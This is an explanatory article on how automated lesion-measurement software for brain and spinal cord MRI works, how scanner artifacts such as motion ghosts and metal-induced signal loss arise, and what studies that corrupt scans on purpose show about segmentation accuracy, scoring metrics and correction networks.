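# Human review of automated lesion measurement in brain and spinal cord MRI

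## How lesion software works and how MRI artifacts arise

Multiple sclerosis (MS) is a chronic disease in which the immune system attacks myelin, the insulating sheath around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. The attacks leave lesions, areas of damaged tissue that show up on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Doctors follow the disease largely by looking for new lesions. A patient can have dozens, and someone has to compare each one with the previous scan, so several companies sell software that outlines, counts and measures lesions automatically. Similar programs exist for tumours, strokes, small bleeds and the malformations behind some epilepsies. The images that all these programs analyse can contain artifacts, features that come from the scanning process rather than the patient's tissue. An artifact can look like a lesion or hide one, and radiologists still have to tell the two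 apart.

Wattjes, Lukas and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Panel Consensus Guidelines of the German Society of Neuroradiology*, show one patient's follow-up scans. The newer scan has a bright spot low in the back of the brain, in the region of the brainstem and cerebellum, where the older scan has ordinary tissue. The patient had noticed no symptoms. A radiologist comparing the scans has to decide whether the spot is tissue or an artifact and, if it is tissue, whether it is new or was just hard to see last time. According to the nationwide study *Risk of T2 lesions when discontinuing fingolimod*, Danish radiologists report a new lesion when a bright area larger than 3 mm appears and nothing else, such as a small stroke, explains it better. They call an old lesion enlarging when it has grown by more than 50%.

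A spot of that size can affect treatment decisions. Neurologists aim for "no evidence of disease activity", which the 2024 review *The new era of artificial intelligence in neuroradiology* defines as ruling out any new or growing lesion. Buchka, Mansmann and Havla (2026), in *From MRI activity to treatment escalation in relapsing multiple sclerosis*, cite a 2016 survey in which 66% of US neurologists would consider changing the treatment after two or more new lesions. A patient with one real new lesion would reach that threshold with just one false one. In the 2025 expert consensus *The use of high-efficacy disease-modifying therapies in multiple sclerosis*, 98.1% agreed with a list of reasons for switching early to a stronger drug that includes a single new lesion.

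Actual practice looks more relaxed, at least for patients who already take a strong drug. In *Value of Annual MRI Monitoring in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* (2026), a study of people on ocrelizumab, 23 patients had new activity on MRI, but only three changed treatment, and all three also had symptoms. A Greek expert panel, in *Building Towards Initiation, Moderation, De-Escalation and Cessation of Disease-Modifying Treatments* (2026), found no universally accepted definition of an inadequate response to treatment. Buchka and colleagues caution that even a real new lesion proves only that inflammation has occurred and is a poor predictor of the individual patient's future. In the study behind one well-known risk score, only 37% of the people scored as high risk got worse. So a new lesion can change treatment but often doesn't, and the consequences of a software error depend on which drug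 the patient takes and how close the neurologist already is to changing it.

Lesion software gives the radiologist an initial result. *Evaluation of two AI techniques for the detection of new T2/FLAIR lesions* (Mastilović, Heinzlef and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial program called Pixyl.Neuro.MS, which lays a coloured mask over the scan. A mask is the set of voxels, the small volume elements of a scan, that the program assigns to lesions. New lesions are shown in red, stable ones in blue and enlarging ones in yellow. The program also reports the number of lesions and the size and class of each. *Changes in MRI Workflow of Multiple Sclerosis after Introduction of an AI-Software* (Rathmann, Hemkemeier and colleagues, 2024) followed the use of another program, mdbrain, in a German hospital. This program also breaks down lesion count and volume by brain region.

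### From scan to lesion count

An MRI sequence is a timed series of radio pulses and magnetic field changes, and the timing determines which tissues look bright. On a T2-weighted scan, both lesions and fluid are bright, so a lesion beside the brain's fluid-filled ventricles is easy to overlook. FLAIR (fluid-attenuated inversion recovery) makes such lesions easier to see by first applying an extra pulse that inverts the magnetisation of all tissues. The magnetisation then recovers at a different speed in each tissue, and the scanner starts measuring when the fluid's magnetisation passes through zero, so the fluid looks dark while the lesion stays bright. T1-weighted scans show anatomy and, after an injection of contrast agent, active inflammation. Diffusion-weighted scans show fresh strokes, and susceptibility-weighted scans show blood products and iron.

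For MS follow-up, Wattjes and colleagues recommend a three-dimensional FLAIR scan with voxels of 1 mm or less, plus a T2-weighted scan when the FLAIR is poor. They also recommend scanning at least every 12 months, with the same scanner and settings each time. Consistency matters because a change of settings alters brightness and contrast throughout the image, and comparison software can't easily distinguish that from a change in the patient.

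The software then removes the skull and scalp from the image and corrects for uneven brightness, which arises because the receiving coils pick up some parts of the head more strongly than others. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026) models the unevenness as a smooth field that multiplies every voxel, equal to 1 at the centre of the image and falling towards the corners. These steps can also fail. *Simulated MRI Artifacts* (Wang, Noll and colleagues, 2022) lists three failures unrelated to the physics of scanning: leftover skull, two sequences out of alignment, and a mislabelled sequence, such as a T1 scan entered as FLAIR.

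MRI brightness has no fixed units, so the software must also normalise it. A common method is the z-score: subtract the mean brightness of the brain from each voxel and divide by the standard deviation. Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) do this separately for each scan in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*. An artifact in one corner can therefore change the normalised values everywhere else. Suppose the brain has a mean brightness of 100 and a standard deviation of 25. A lesion at 200 then scores 4. If a patch of false brightness raises the mean to 105 and the standard deviation to 40, the same lesion, still at 200, scores about 2.4 and appears much fainter in the network's input.

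Registration aligns the new scan with the old one so that the same anatomy lies at the same coordinates. Because a head hardly changes shape, this mostly means finding three shifts and three rotations. Even a small error can make a stable lesion appear to change. If the scans are misaligned by 1 mm, a spherical lesion 10 mm across will have a crescent of about 78 mm³ on one side that is marked as lesion in the new scan and healthy tissue in the old one. That is more than five times the volume of a sphere 3 mm across, the size at which radiologists start to report a new lesion.

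The network then segments the image by marking lesion voxels. Most current programs use some form of U-Net, a neural network with two halves (described in Minagar and Sahraian, 2026, *Mechanistic Insights into the Role of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*). The first half, the encoder, runs the image through layers of small filters and shrinks it at each stage. Early layers respond to edges, while later ones combine information from a wider area of the brain, enough to represent a bright oval that touches a ventricle. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result back to full size. Because shrinking blurs the exact position of borders, skip connections copy the detailed output of each encoder stage to the decoder stage of the same size. LST-AI, a free program for MS, averages the outputs of three such networks, which its developers trained on 491 scan pairs with expert outlines.

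Lesions occupy a small share of the brain's voxels, which affects both training and scoring. In a patient with 5,000 mm³ of lesions in a brain of 1.2 million mm³, lesions fill about 0.4% of the brain, so a network that marked nothing would label 99.6% of voxels correctly. Developers therefore use a training penalty that weighs missed lesion voxels more heavily. The network learns a combination of brightness, shape and position. Unless it was trained on correctly outlined scans that contained artifacts, it has little basis for distinguishing a bright artifact beside a ventricle from a bright lesion there.

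The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each voxel, and the software labels the voxel as lesion if that number exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. A lower threshold finds more faint lesions but also more false ones. The software then groups touching lesion voxels into connected components and counts each group as one lesion. The count is therefore more sensitive to small labeling differences than the volume is. For example, a bridge one voxel wide merges two lesions into one but adds little volume.

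Software can compare a scan with an earlier one in several ways. The simplest is to subtract one mask from the other, or one image from the other, as Wattjes and colleagues do to display the silent lesion in their example. The developers of mdbrain trained a separate network that takes in both scans and labels each lesion old, new or enlarged. Errors from all the earlier steps can affect this comparison. In the 35 patients whom Mastilović and colleagues studied, Pixyl.Neuro.MS marked 61 false new lesions, while the reference standard, the expert annotation treated as correct, contained 21 real ones. They attribute 24 of the 61 to artifacts and most of the others to registration errors and to old lesions that had slowly grown. Two of the paper's authors work for the software firms, and the readers who set the reference could see the programs' output. Both facts would, if anything, make the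 number of false lesions too low.

### What the reviewer does

In human review, a radiologist compares the mask with the source images and accepts, corrects or rejects it. At the hospital in Greifswald that Rathmann and colleagues describe, radiologists are instructed to check every software finding, and a neuroradiologist then reviews and corrects the whole result before final approval. A neuroradiologist there told the interviewers that the task had changed from comparing every spot to checking whether the software was right.

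The radiologist checks each red mark and also searches for lesions that the software has missed. To check a mark, the radiologist looks at the same place on both scans, in more than one plane and if possible on a second sequence, since a real lesion should normally appear on T2 as well as on FLAIR. Searching for missed lesions is harder because no mark shows where to look, and a reviewer who checks only the red marks will not find them. Where the image is too poor to judge, the radiologist may have to report no result. For example, Wattjes and colleagues leave lesions with an iron-rich rim out of the count when metal or air has disturbed that part of the image. They also do not yet recommend commercial AI tools for general use in MS, because evidence of clinical value is limited.

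To recognise an artifact, a reviewer has to know what artifacts look like, and their appearance follows from how the scanner builds its image.

### K-space and movement

A camera records each point of a scene directly. An MRI scanner records waves. Its raw data, called k-space, hold the strength and phase of every wave of brightness that together make up the picture, from broad ones that span the head to fine ones a couple of millimetres long. In one dimension, if I(x) is the brightness at position x, the scanner measures

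S(k) = ∫ I(x) · exp(−i2πkx) dx

where k is the number of waves per millimetre. The computer then runs the calculation backwards to get the image. The centre of k-space, where k is small, carries the smooth content, as the paper *Automated Detection of Motion Artefacts in MR Imaging Using Decision Forests* explains, and the outer part carries the edges.

Because each wave stretches across the whole picture, an error in one sample affects the entire image. Zaitsev, Maclaren and Herbst (2015) begin their account of movement in *Motion Artefacts in MRI* with this point. In the extreme case, called a spike, electrical interference makes a single sample far too strong and covers the entire image with stripes.

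The scanner usually fills k-space line by line. Samples within a line are taken microseconds apart, but the next line has to wait for the next repetition of the pulse sequence. The gap between neighbouring lines therefore equals the repetition time, according to *k-Space tutorial*, which can be half a second or several seconds. A patient can move much farther during that gap than between two samples in the same line, so motion artifacts spread mainly along the phase-encoding direction, the image axis that runs across the lines.

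What movement does to the data is easy to write down. If the head shifts by a distance d, every sample gets multiplied by

exp(−i2πkd)

The strength of each wave stays the same, but its phase changes by an amount that grows with k. For a 2 mm shift, the phase of a wave 200 mm long changes by 1% of a cycle, which hardly matters. The phase of a wave 4 mm long changes by half a cycle, so its bright bands fall where its dark bands should be. If the patient held the new position for the entire scan, all lines would have the same d, and the image would be shifted by 2 mm but otherwise unharmed. Artifacts arise when some lines have d = 0 and others have d = 2 mm, because the computer reconstructs the image as if the head had stayed still, and no single head position fits all the lines.

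The effect of a movement on the image depends as much on its timing as on its size. Zaitsev and colleagues simulated a single sudden turn of 10° at different moments. The effect was negligible when the turn left only an eighth of k-space inconsistent, all of it far from the centre. The image got worse the closer to the centre the turn came, because most of the signal's energy lies there. Slow drift did surprisingly little harm when the scanner collected the lines in order, but caused marked ghosting when it collected them in two interleaved passes. They ran these simulations on an artificial test image, and note that the point at which artifacts become visible depends on the picture, especially on small features with high contrast. An MS lesion on FLAIR is such a feature. *An Exploration of Motion‐Sampling Interactions in 3D MRI for Neuroimaging* (2025) discusses a further weakness of three-dimensional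 scans, which the guidelines prefer for MS. Because these scans collect one large block of k-space over a long time, a movement at any moment makes parts of that block inconsistent with each other.

Irregular movement blurs edges and smears faint stripes across the image. Regular movement, such as breathing or the pulse, produces ghosts: displaced copies of the moving structure at fixed distances. For a scan that records one line per repetition, the distance in pixels is

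repetition time × number of lines ÷ period of the movement

With a repetition time of 0.5 s, 256 lines and a breath every 4 s, the scanner records eight lines per breath. The error in the data therefore repeats every eight lines, and the ghosts lie 0.5 × 256 ÷ 4 = 32 pixels apart. If the pixels are 1 mm wide, a ghost of the bright fat under the scalp can appear about 3 cm deeper, in the white matter. Pai, Boutet and colleagues (2025) give the same relation in *Differentiating CSF flow artifacts from pathology* and add that the spacing also grows with the number of times the scanner repeats and averages each line. In fast sequences, which record many lines per repetition, the spacing also depends on the order of the lines.

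This can happen even when the patient lies still, because cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain and spinal cord, pulses with every heartbeat. Pai and colleagues show FLAIR images in which ghosts of this fluid form bright bands across the lower brain. Fluid can also look falsely bright because FLAIR darkens only fluid that has received the inverting pulse. Fluid that flows quickly into the slice after the pulse stays bright, most often in the third and fourth ventricles. Mastilović and colleagues show a false new lesion at a border between fluid and brain. Flow can also erase signal when fluid leaves the slice between two pulses, or when fast and slow fluid share a voxel and their phases cancel.

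Radiologists have some good tests for telling a ghost from a lesion. A ghost forms a band that runs straight through brain, fluid and bone, in line with the structure that caused it along the phase-encoding direction. If the patient is still in the scanner, the technician can swap the phase-encoding and frequency-encoding directions and repeat the scan. A ghost will move to the other axis, while a lesion will stay where it is. Software that receives only the finished image can't use this test, and a radiologist who opens the case the next morning would have to call the patient back.

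### Metal, air and blood

The other main type of artifact comes from magnetic susceptibility, the degree to which a material becomes magnetised in the scanner's field. Metal, air, bone and blood products differ from brain tissue in susceptibility and distort the field around them. Hydrogen nuclei, the source of the MRI signal, turn at a rate proportional to the local field, about 128 million times per second in a 3-tesla scanner. Near a dental brace or an air-filled sinus, they turn slightly faster or slower than expected.

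The first result is loss of signal. A voxel's signal is the sum of the contributions of all its nuclei, which add up only while they point the same way. Where the field varies within a voxel, some nuclei rotate faster than others and the sum shrinks, which is called dephasing. If the frequencies in a voxel spread evenly over 50 Hz and the scanner waits 20 milliseconds before it measures, the nuclei fan out over one full turn (50 × 0.02 = 1) and cancel completely. The voxel then appears black, and any lesion in it is invisible. Spin-echo sequences, which include most FLAIR and T2 scans, reverse much of the dephasing with an extra pulse. Gradient-echo sequences don't, which makes them poor near metal but very good at finding small bleeds, because bleeds also cause dephasing. Microbleeds and artifacts on these scans therefore differ mostly in location and shape.

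Wang and colleagues note that metal can also cause false high signal. On FLAIR, this can happen because the inverting pulse covers only a certain range of frequencies. Fluid near metal may fall outside that range, so the pulse doesn't invert its signal and it stays bright, much like the fast-flowing fluid above.

The third effect is displacement. The scanner works out position from frequency and phase, so tissue with the wrong frequency ends up in the wrong place. The size of the error is

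frequency offset ÷ bandwidth per pixel

where the bandwidth per pixel is the difference in frequency that the scanner reads as a step of one pixel. In an ordinary scan this may be 200 Hz, and an offset of 100 Hz moves tissue by half a pixel. Diffusion scans for stroke are another matter. To outrun movement they usually collect a whole slice after a single excitation, a method known as echo-planar imaging. A hundred lines at half a millisecond each take 50 milliseconds, and the bandwidth per pixel along the phase-encoding direction is 1 ÷ 0.05 s = 20 Hz. The same 100 Hz now gives 100 ÷ 20 = 5 pixels. With 2 mm pixels that is 10 mm, from a field error of less than one part in a million.

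Where tissue from several places appears at one spot, the signals add up to a bright patch, which is also how a fresh stroke looks on a diffusion scan. Wattjes and colleagues say that echo-planar scans do badly at the air-filled base of the skull. Displacement also makes registration fail, because no combination of shifts and rotations can undo a distortion that moves one part of the brain by 10 mm and leaves the rest in place.

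### Scoring the result

Researchers measure the harm from these problems by comparing the software's mask with a reference standard marked by experts. Experts disagree about small and faint lesions, so the reference can be wrong, and some of the software's apparent false positives are real lesions that the experts missed.

The most common measure is the Dice score, which measures how much two masks overlap. It is twice their shared volume divided by the sum of their volumes, and it runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Other measures count lesions rather than voxels. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real lesions that the software finds. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of reported lesions that are real. The F1 score combines the two (twice their product divided by their sum). Researchers can also count patients. Sensitivity is then the share of patients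 with new lesions whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without new lesions whom it does not flag. A program can do well when lesions are counted and badly when patients are counted, or the reverse, since one false lesion is enough to flag a patient without new lesions. Two further measures are the error in total lesion volume and the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance between the two outlines after the farthest 5% of points are excluded.

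These measures can give very different results for the same scan. Suppose a patient has one large lesion of 5,000 mm³ and five small ones of 30 mm³ each, and the software outlines the large lesion perfectly but misses the small ones. A 30 mm³ sphere is nearly 4 mm across, which is big enough to report. The software has found only one lesion in six. But the mask and the reference share 5,000 mm³, the mask totals 5,000 mm³ and the reference totals 5,150 mm³, so the Dice score is 2 × 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 5,150) = 0.985, which most developers would be very happy with.

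| Case | Dice score | Lesion sensitivity | Lesion precision | Error in total volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lesion perfect, five small ones missed | 0.985 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 1 | −2.9% |
| Large lesion perfect, one small one missed, one false lesion of equal size | 0.994 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 0% |
| A single lesion of 27 voxels (3 × 3 × 3), outline off by one voxel | 0.667 | 1 in 1 | 1 in 1 | 0% |

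The second case is worse for follow-up. The patient has one large lesion and one small one, and the software misses the small one and marks a false lesion of the same size somewhere else. The total volume and number of lesions are still correct, so a neurologist who reads only the figures in the report cannot notice the error, and the false lesion may well be coloured red for "new". In the third case, the software finds the patient's only lesion in very nearly the right place but gets a mediocre Dice score. Average Dice scores therefore depend heavily on how much disease the test patients have.

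Because of problems like these, Basit and colleagues argue that developers should score MS models lesion by lesion. They split both masks into connected components, pair each real lesion with the detected lesion that overlaps it best, and report results separately by size. They ran five models on two public collections of MS scans, with 24 and 22 test cases. nnU-Net, the strongest model overall, found 82% of lesions larger than 400 voxels in the first collection and 88% in the second. It found 61% and 54% of lesions between 10 and 100 voxels, and 10% and 5% of lesions smaller than 10 voxels.

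The lowest figures look worse than they are. At the 1 mm spacing that Basit and colleagues used for training, a ball 3 mm across fills about 14 voxels, so most lesions in the smallest group are too small for a radiologist to report. The matching rule also penalizes small lesions heavily, because a pair counts only if the shared volume exceeds 35% of the combined volume. If a model outlines a lesion of 2 × 2 × 2 voxels just one voxel out of place, the shared volume is 4 of 12 voxels, or 33%, and the rule counts one missed lesion and one false one. The errors in the group from 10 to 100 voxels are harder to discount. This group contains the 3 to 5 mm spots that a follow-up reading depends on, and the best of the five models missed, or outlined too poorly to match, 39% of them in one collection and 46% in the other.

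## What happens when scans are corrupted on purpose

A program that marks a false lesion on a blurred scan might have made the same mistake on a sharp scan of the same patient. Studies of ordinary patients can't easily show whether the blur caused the error, because people who move in the scanner differ from people who lie still. Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026), in *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI and its impact*, cite earlier work in which younger people moved more, as did people with ADHD, autism or schizophrenia. If the lesion masks are worse for people who moved, the cause could be the movement or a difference in their brains.

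To test how artifacts affect the software, researchers can add one artifact to a clean scan at a known strength, run the software on both scans and compare the lesion masks. The anatomy is the same in both versions, so the expert outline of the clean scan still applies, and any change in the mask must come from the artifact. Researchers can also raise the strength step by step to find the level at which the software starts to fail.

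### Seven faults in tumour scans

Wang and colleagues ran an early systematic test of this kind in 2022. They borrowed the idea from aviation and nuclear engineering, where safety engineers list possible faults and rate each by how severe, frequent and detectable it is. Simulating a fault measures only its severity, so a large drop in their results doesn't mean the fault is common.

They tested a U-Net that outlines gliomas, tumours that arise from the brain's supporting tissue. It takes in four sequences (T1 with and without contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR) and marks the whole tumour, including the swelling around it. The test scans came from 34 patients with glioblastoma, the most aggressive type, and 44 with low-grade glioma. To simulate motion, they calculated the k-space data for ten head positions and spliced pieces of them into the original data. Because the public scans came without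 skulls, they first drew a bright artificial rim around each brain to produce realistic ghosts, then removed it afterwards. They kept the random pattern the same for each patient as they increased the strength.

The table gives the average Dice score at the strongest setting of each fault. In aliasing, part of the head wraps around to the opposite side of the image.

| Fault | Sequences affected | Glioblastoma | Low-grade glioma |
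|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.907 | 0.868 |
| T1 scan labelled as FLAIR | FLAIR | 0.492 | 0.218 |
| Misalignment | FLAIR | 0.666 | 0.523 |
| Motion | FLAIR | 0.720 | 0.603 |
| Uneven brightness | all four | 0.768 | 0.663 |
| Signal loss from metal | all four | 0.850 | 0.791 |
| Leftover skull | all four | 0.890 | 0.832 |
| Aliasing | FLAIR | 0.890 | 0.815 |

Scores for the top quarter of entries in the 2018 competition that supplied the scans differed by less than 0.025, which is much smaller than the drop a corrupted scan can cause.

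Corrupting FLAIR lowered the score most. The same motion applied to the plain T1 scan lowered it only to 0.864 in glioblastoma and 0.782 in low-grade glioma. This is probably because the swelling is bright on FLAIR and usually surrounds the solid tumour, so a network can find nearly the whole target from that one sequence. Radiologists use FLAIR in the same way. Low-grade gliomas also tend to take up little contrast agent, so the network has less other information to use when FLAIR is corrupted.

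This also explains why mislabelling did the most harm. The network had been trained to associate tumour with brightness, but the tumour and its swelling are dark on a T1 scan, and in many cases the network missed the tumour completely. The mistake is easy to make, because a hospital may store a T1 scan under the name "Ax T1 Flair", and a script that searches for the word FLAIR will then pick the wrong file. A radiologist would notice at once, since white matter is brighter than grey matter on T1 and darker on FLAIR, but only if they looked at the image that the program actually received.

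Signal loss lowered the mean score in glioblastoma by only 0.057, but the standard deviation between patients rose from 0.043 to 0.172. In low-grade glioma, the standard deviation rose from 0.098 to 0.201. If 30 of the 34 glioblastoma patients kept a score of 0.907 and four fell to 0.42, the mean would be the reported 0.850 and the standard deviation about 0.16. The real results may well look like this, with most patients unaffected and a few masks badly wrong. A hospital that knew only the mean would expect slightly worse masks for every patient.

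The strongest settings allow nods of up to 45° and shifts of up to 12 mm (the shift limit comes from the paper's table of settings, but its text gives about 6 mm). A technician would normally repeat a scan with that much movement. Wang and colleagues wanted to test the program to the point of failure, so the figures in the table describe the worst case, not a typical patient.

### Smaller movements

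An older experiment shows that much less movement can be enough to reduce segmentation accuracy. Mathai, Wang and Cross (2020), in *Assessing Lesion Segmentation Bias of Neural Networks on Motion Corrupted Brain MRI*, simulated shifts of 2 to 4 voxels and rotations of 1° to 3° in contrast-enhanced T1 scans of aggressive gliomas. Five networks trained on clean scans had average Dice scores between 0.64 and 0.70 on clean test scans. Their scores fell to between 0.40 and 0.55 on a test set with motion, even though about a quarter of its scans had no added motion.

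Wang and colleagues applied far stronger motion to the same type of scan, but their program lost only 0.012 in glioblastoma, probably because it still had three clean sequences, whereas the networks of Mathai and colleagues had only the damaged one. Real patients fall between these two cases, since someone who is restless during the FLAIR scan will often be restless during the T2 scan too. Tests that damage one sequence at a time therefore probably make programs look more robust than they are.

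### Stability and accuracy

In August 2026, Mielcarz and colleagues published a larger test with 95 glioma patients from six diagnostic centres in Nigeria. They applied seven artifacts at five strengths to each patient's four sequences, which gave 13,300 damaged volumes.

Most of their study concerns pretrained encoders, networks trained on large collections of unlabelled scans to turn an image into a list of numbers. Developers use these numbers to build other programs, including some that outline lesions. An encoder that reacts strongly to artifacts could pass the problem on to every program built on it. Mielcarz and colleagues checked whether patients whose scans had similar numbers before the damage still had similar numbers afterwards.

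Robustness varied widely among the five encoders. 3DINO, trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, was the most stable. NeuroVFM, trained on 5.24 million brain volumes, was stable under blur and ghosting, but k-space spikes changed its output markedly. BrainIAC, trained on 32,015 brain scans, was the most sensitive. Neither more training data nor specialising in the brain guaranteed robustness. The encoders also differ in architecture and training method, so the comparison can't show why 3DINO was more stable.

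In a separate experiment, Mielcarz and colleagues ran the damaged scans through TumorSynth, a program that outlines tumours and 17 kinds of healthy tissue and uses none of the five encoders. Ghosting did the most harm. The average Dice score was 0.79 at the mildest setting and 0.69 at the strongest, and the program marked implausible regions outside the main anatomy. Noise had the second-largest effect, followed by blur and uneven brightness.

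Each score measures how closely TumorSynth's mask of the damaged scan matches its own mask of the clean scan. A program that outlined the same wrong region both times would score 1, so the scores measure stability rather than accuracy. An undamaged scan scores 1 by definition, so the mildest ghosting lowered the score by 0.21, about twice the further drop from mildest to strongest. It is unclear how this relates to hospital scans, because Mielcarz and colleagues chose the strengths by eye and did not calibrate them against clinical image quality. They also averaged over all 18 labels, so the score mostly reflects healthy tissue, and the tumour masks alone may have scored higher or lower than 0.79.

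Uneven brightness had a large effect on Wang and colleagues' U-Net but a small one on TumorSynth. Part of the difference comes from how the teams simulated it. Wang and colleagues used several bright patches near the edge of the brain, while Mielcarz and colleagues used a single smooth field. But TumorSynth's developers also designed it for scans of any contrast. A hospital therefore can't assume that results for one program apply to another.

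### Volunteers who nod on request

Some researchers have used real movement instead of simulating it. In *Effect of head motion-induced artefacts on the reliability*, Kemenczky, Vakli and colleagues (2022) scanned 110 healthy volunteers three times each. The volunteers lay still for one scan, nodded five times during another and ten times during the third. Five radiologists rated the image quality. Of the 177 scans with movement included in the comparison, they rated 11 good, 75 medium and 91 bad.

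Kemenczky and colleagues compared the masks from the moving scans with the mask from the same person's still scan. They tested three neural networks and FreeSurfer, an older, widely used program based on a statistical atlas of the brain. For structures deep in the brain, the two best networks both had a median Dice score of 0.96 when both scans were good. When the second scan was bad, their scores were 0.92 and 0.93. Even two good scans of one person never give identical masks, so 0.96 is the baseline, and movement lowered these networks' scores by only 0.03 to 0.04. FreeSurfer's score fell from 0.92 to 0.88, and it produced no mask for five of the bad scans. The comparison leaves out those five, which makes FreeSurfer look better than it was, although a missing mask is easy to notice.

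This is far milder than the losses in the tumour experiments, most likely because Kemenczky and colleagues outlined normal anatomy. The thalamus, for example, is centimetres long and in nearly the same place in everyone. A network that has learned its usual position can draw a good outline even from a scan that radiologists call bad. An MS lesion may be 3 mm across and can appear in many places, so prior knowledge of anatomy helps much less. The results show that real movement does not always ruin a mask, but they provide little evidence about small lesions.

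Researchers can also use the still and moving scans to check the simulations. The public collection MR-ART contains such scans from 148 healthy adults who followed the same nodding instructions, along with neuroradiologists' quality ratings. Bricout and colleagues used MR-ART and 14 other collections in their 2026 study, with mixed results.

Simulated motion reproduced a known error, which is that FreeSurfer measures the cortex as thinner than it is when people move. Bricout and colleagues added simulated motion to clean scans and found a loss of about 0.15 mm of cortex for each millimetre of movement. In 12 of the 15 collections of real scans, they found a significant link between thickness and movement estimated from the images, with an average loss of about 0.21 mm.

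Bricout and colleagues had trained the network that made those estimates purely on simulated motion. An early version explained 94% of the variation in movement in simulated test scans, but its estimates had a rank correlation of just 0.11 with the neuroradiologists' ratings of the real scans in MR-ART. When they added random noise, blur and contrast changes to the training images, the score on simulated scans dropped slightly, to 90%, but the correlation with the ratings rose to 0.71. The early version had apparently learned features specific to the simulator. Wang and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2022, when they advised caution about using their own artifacts as training material.

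Simulators that only shift and rotate a finished image also leave out the changes in the magnetic field that head movement causes. *Physics-Aware Motion Simulation for T2∗-Weighted Brain MRI* (2023), which deals with gradient-echo scans, compares simulated images with a real case to show that a realistic pattern requires these field changes.

### Training on damaged scans

Mathai and colleagues also tried adding artifacts to the training data, since a network may fail on them because it has never seen any. Averaged over their five networks, the Dice score was 0.67 on clean scans and 0.47 on the set with motion. Training on a random mixture of clean and damaged scans raised the score on the motion set to 0.58, recovering a little over half of the loss. Presenting the training scans in order of difficulty, from no motion to severe motion, raised it to 0.66, an almost complete recovery.

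The second figure is probably too optimistic. The training and test scans came from the same simulator, so the networks may have learned its particular pattern, as the early version of Bricout and colleagues' network did. It is also odd that the order of the scans mattered so much. Mathai and colleagues suggest that learning was unstable when the order was random, but they trained for no more than 30 passes through the data. Longer training might have closed part of the gap without a special order.

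Developers now use simulated artifacts in ordinary training. For example, *Deep Learning-Based Regional White Matter Hyperintensity Mapping as a Robust Biomarker* (2025) describes a network trained on scans with added noise, uneven brightness and simulated motion. White matter hyperintensities are bright patches on FLAIR, common in older people with diseased small blood vessels. They resemble MS lesions, so results for them are more relevant to MS than results for tumours are.

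Phitidis, Whiteley and colleagues (2026), in *Hetero-modal learning and corruption-resistant hetero-modal inference for joint segmentation*, went further with a network that outlines both these patches and strokes. They used T1, T2, FLAIR and diffusion scans from 206 stroke patients. They added both mild artifacts and damage severe enough to make a scan nearly or completely useless. The network also has a component that assigns relative weights to the four sequences at each place in the brain, which they penalised during training whenever it gave weight to a ruined scan.

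With four clean sequences, the network had an average Dice score of 0.663 for white matter patches. The score fell to 0.588 both when Phitidis and colleagues added heavy noise to the FLAIR scan and when they left FLAIR out. The network had learned to treat a corrupted scan as a missing one. This is useful because a simpler U-Net with the same training did worse with a noisy FLAIR scan (0.565) than without FLAIR (0.579). For stroke lesions, noise lowered the new network's score from 0.468 to 0.403, again almost the same as without FLAIR. The protection barely reduced performance on clean scans.

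But a network that ignores a bad scan also loses the information in it. The 0.075 drop in Dice for white matter patches comes from working without FLAIR, and training can't recover lesions that no other sequence shows. The test is also an easy one, because a scan buried in noise looks so different from a clean scan that a network can learn to reject it, as a radiologist would. A single ghost across an otherwise good FLAIR scan is harder, because the network has to keep most of the image and discount one small part. Encouragingly, under severe uneven brightness, the component reduced the weight of FLAIR only where the damage was worst. Phitidis and colleagues had no naturally corrupted scans to test on, trained each network once and reported only Dice scores.

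### Repairing the image first

The other remedy is to remove the artifact before the lesion software processes the scan. A correction network takes in a blurred image and produces a sharp one, usually after training on pairs of clean scans and artificially corrupted copies.

Motion correction works very well on simulated motion. Safari, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Model for MRI Brain Motion Correction*, measured each image's structural similarity to the clean original, where 1 means identical. Correction raised it from 0.75 to 0.97 under heavy simulated motion. For the real nodding scans in MR-ART, it rose from 0.72 to 0.87 at the lower level of movement and from 0.63 to 0.83 at the higher one, which still left a noticeable difference from the clean originals.

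Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the moving scan and the still scan are separate recordings and would differ even without movement. Another part may come from the simulation, which left the centre of k-space untouched "to preserve image fidelity". Movement does the most damage there, and real patients can move while the scanner is recording it.

A later paper from the same group shows how badly a correction network trained on simulated motion can perform on real motion. In *Motion Artifact-Aware Self-Supervised Representation Learning for 3D Brain MRI Motion Artifact Reduction*, Safari, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on simulated pairs and applied it to MR-ART. They scored the images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured in decibels, which is higher when an image is closer to its reference.

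| Images | Simulated motion | Real motion, milder | Real motion, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 21.87 | 26.01 | 24.50 |
| Network trained on simulated pairs only | 24.56 | 25.05 | 24.09 |
| New method, adapted to real scans | 23.81 | 26.90 | 26.11 |

The network trained only on simulated pairs did best on simulated motion, but by this measure it made the real scans worse. The new method also learns from real scans of people who moved, and it doesn't need a matching still scan for each. At the milder level of movement, it more than halved the error in the measured volume of structures such as the ventricles. Safari and colleagues got this result after adapting the network with other scans from MR-ART, so a hospital would presumably have to adapt it to its own scanner before using it.

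Neither paper measured lesions, and image similarity is not a substitute for measuring them. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a correction network erases a lesion of 14 voxels, about 3 mm across, that was 0.3 brighter than its surroundings. This adds a squared error of 14 × 0.3² = 1.26, or about 0.000001 per voxel when averaged over 1.2 million brain voxels. An image with a ratio of 26.9 decibels already has an average squared error of about 0.002, so losing the lesion would lower the ratio by roughly 0.002 decibels, too little to show in the table above. A network could delete every new MS lesion in the test set and still get a better similarity score.

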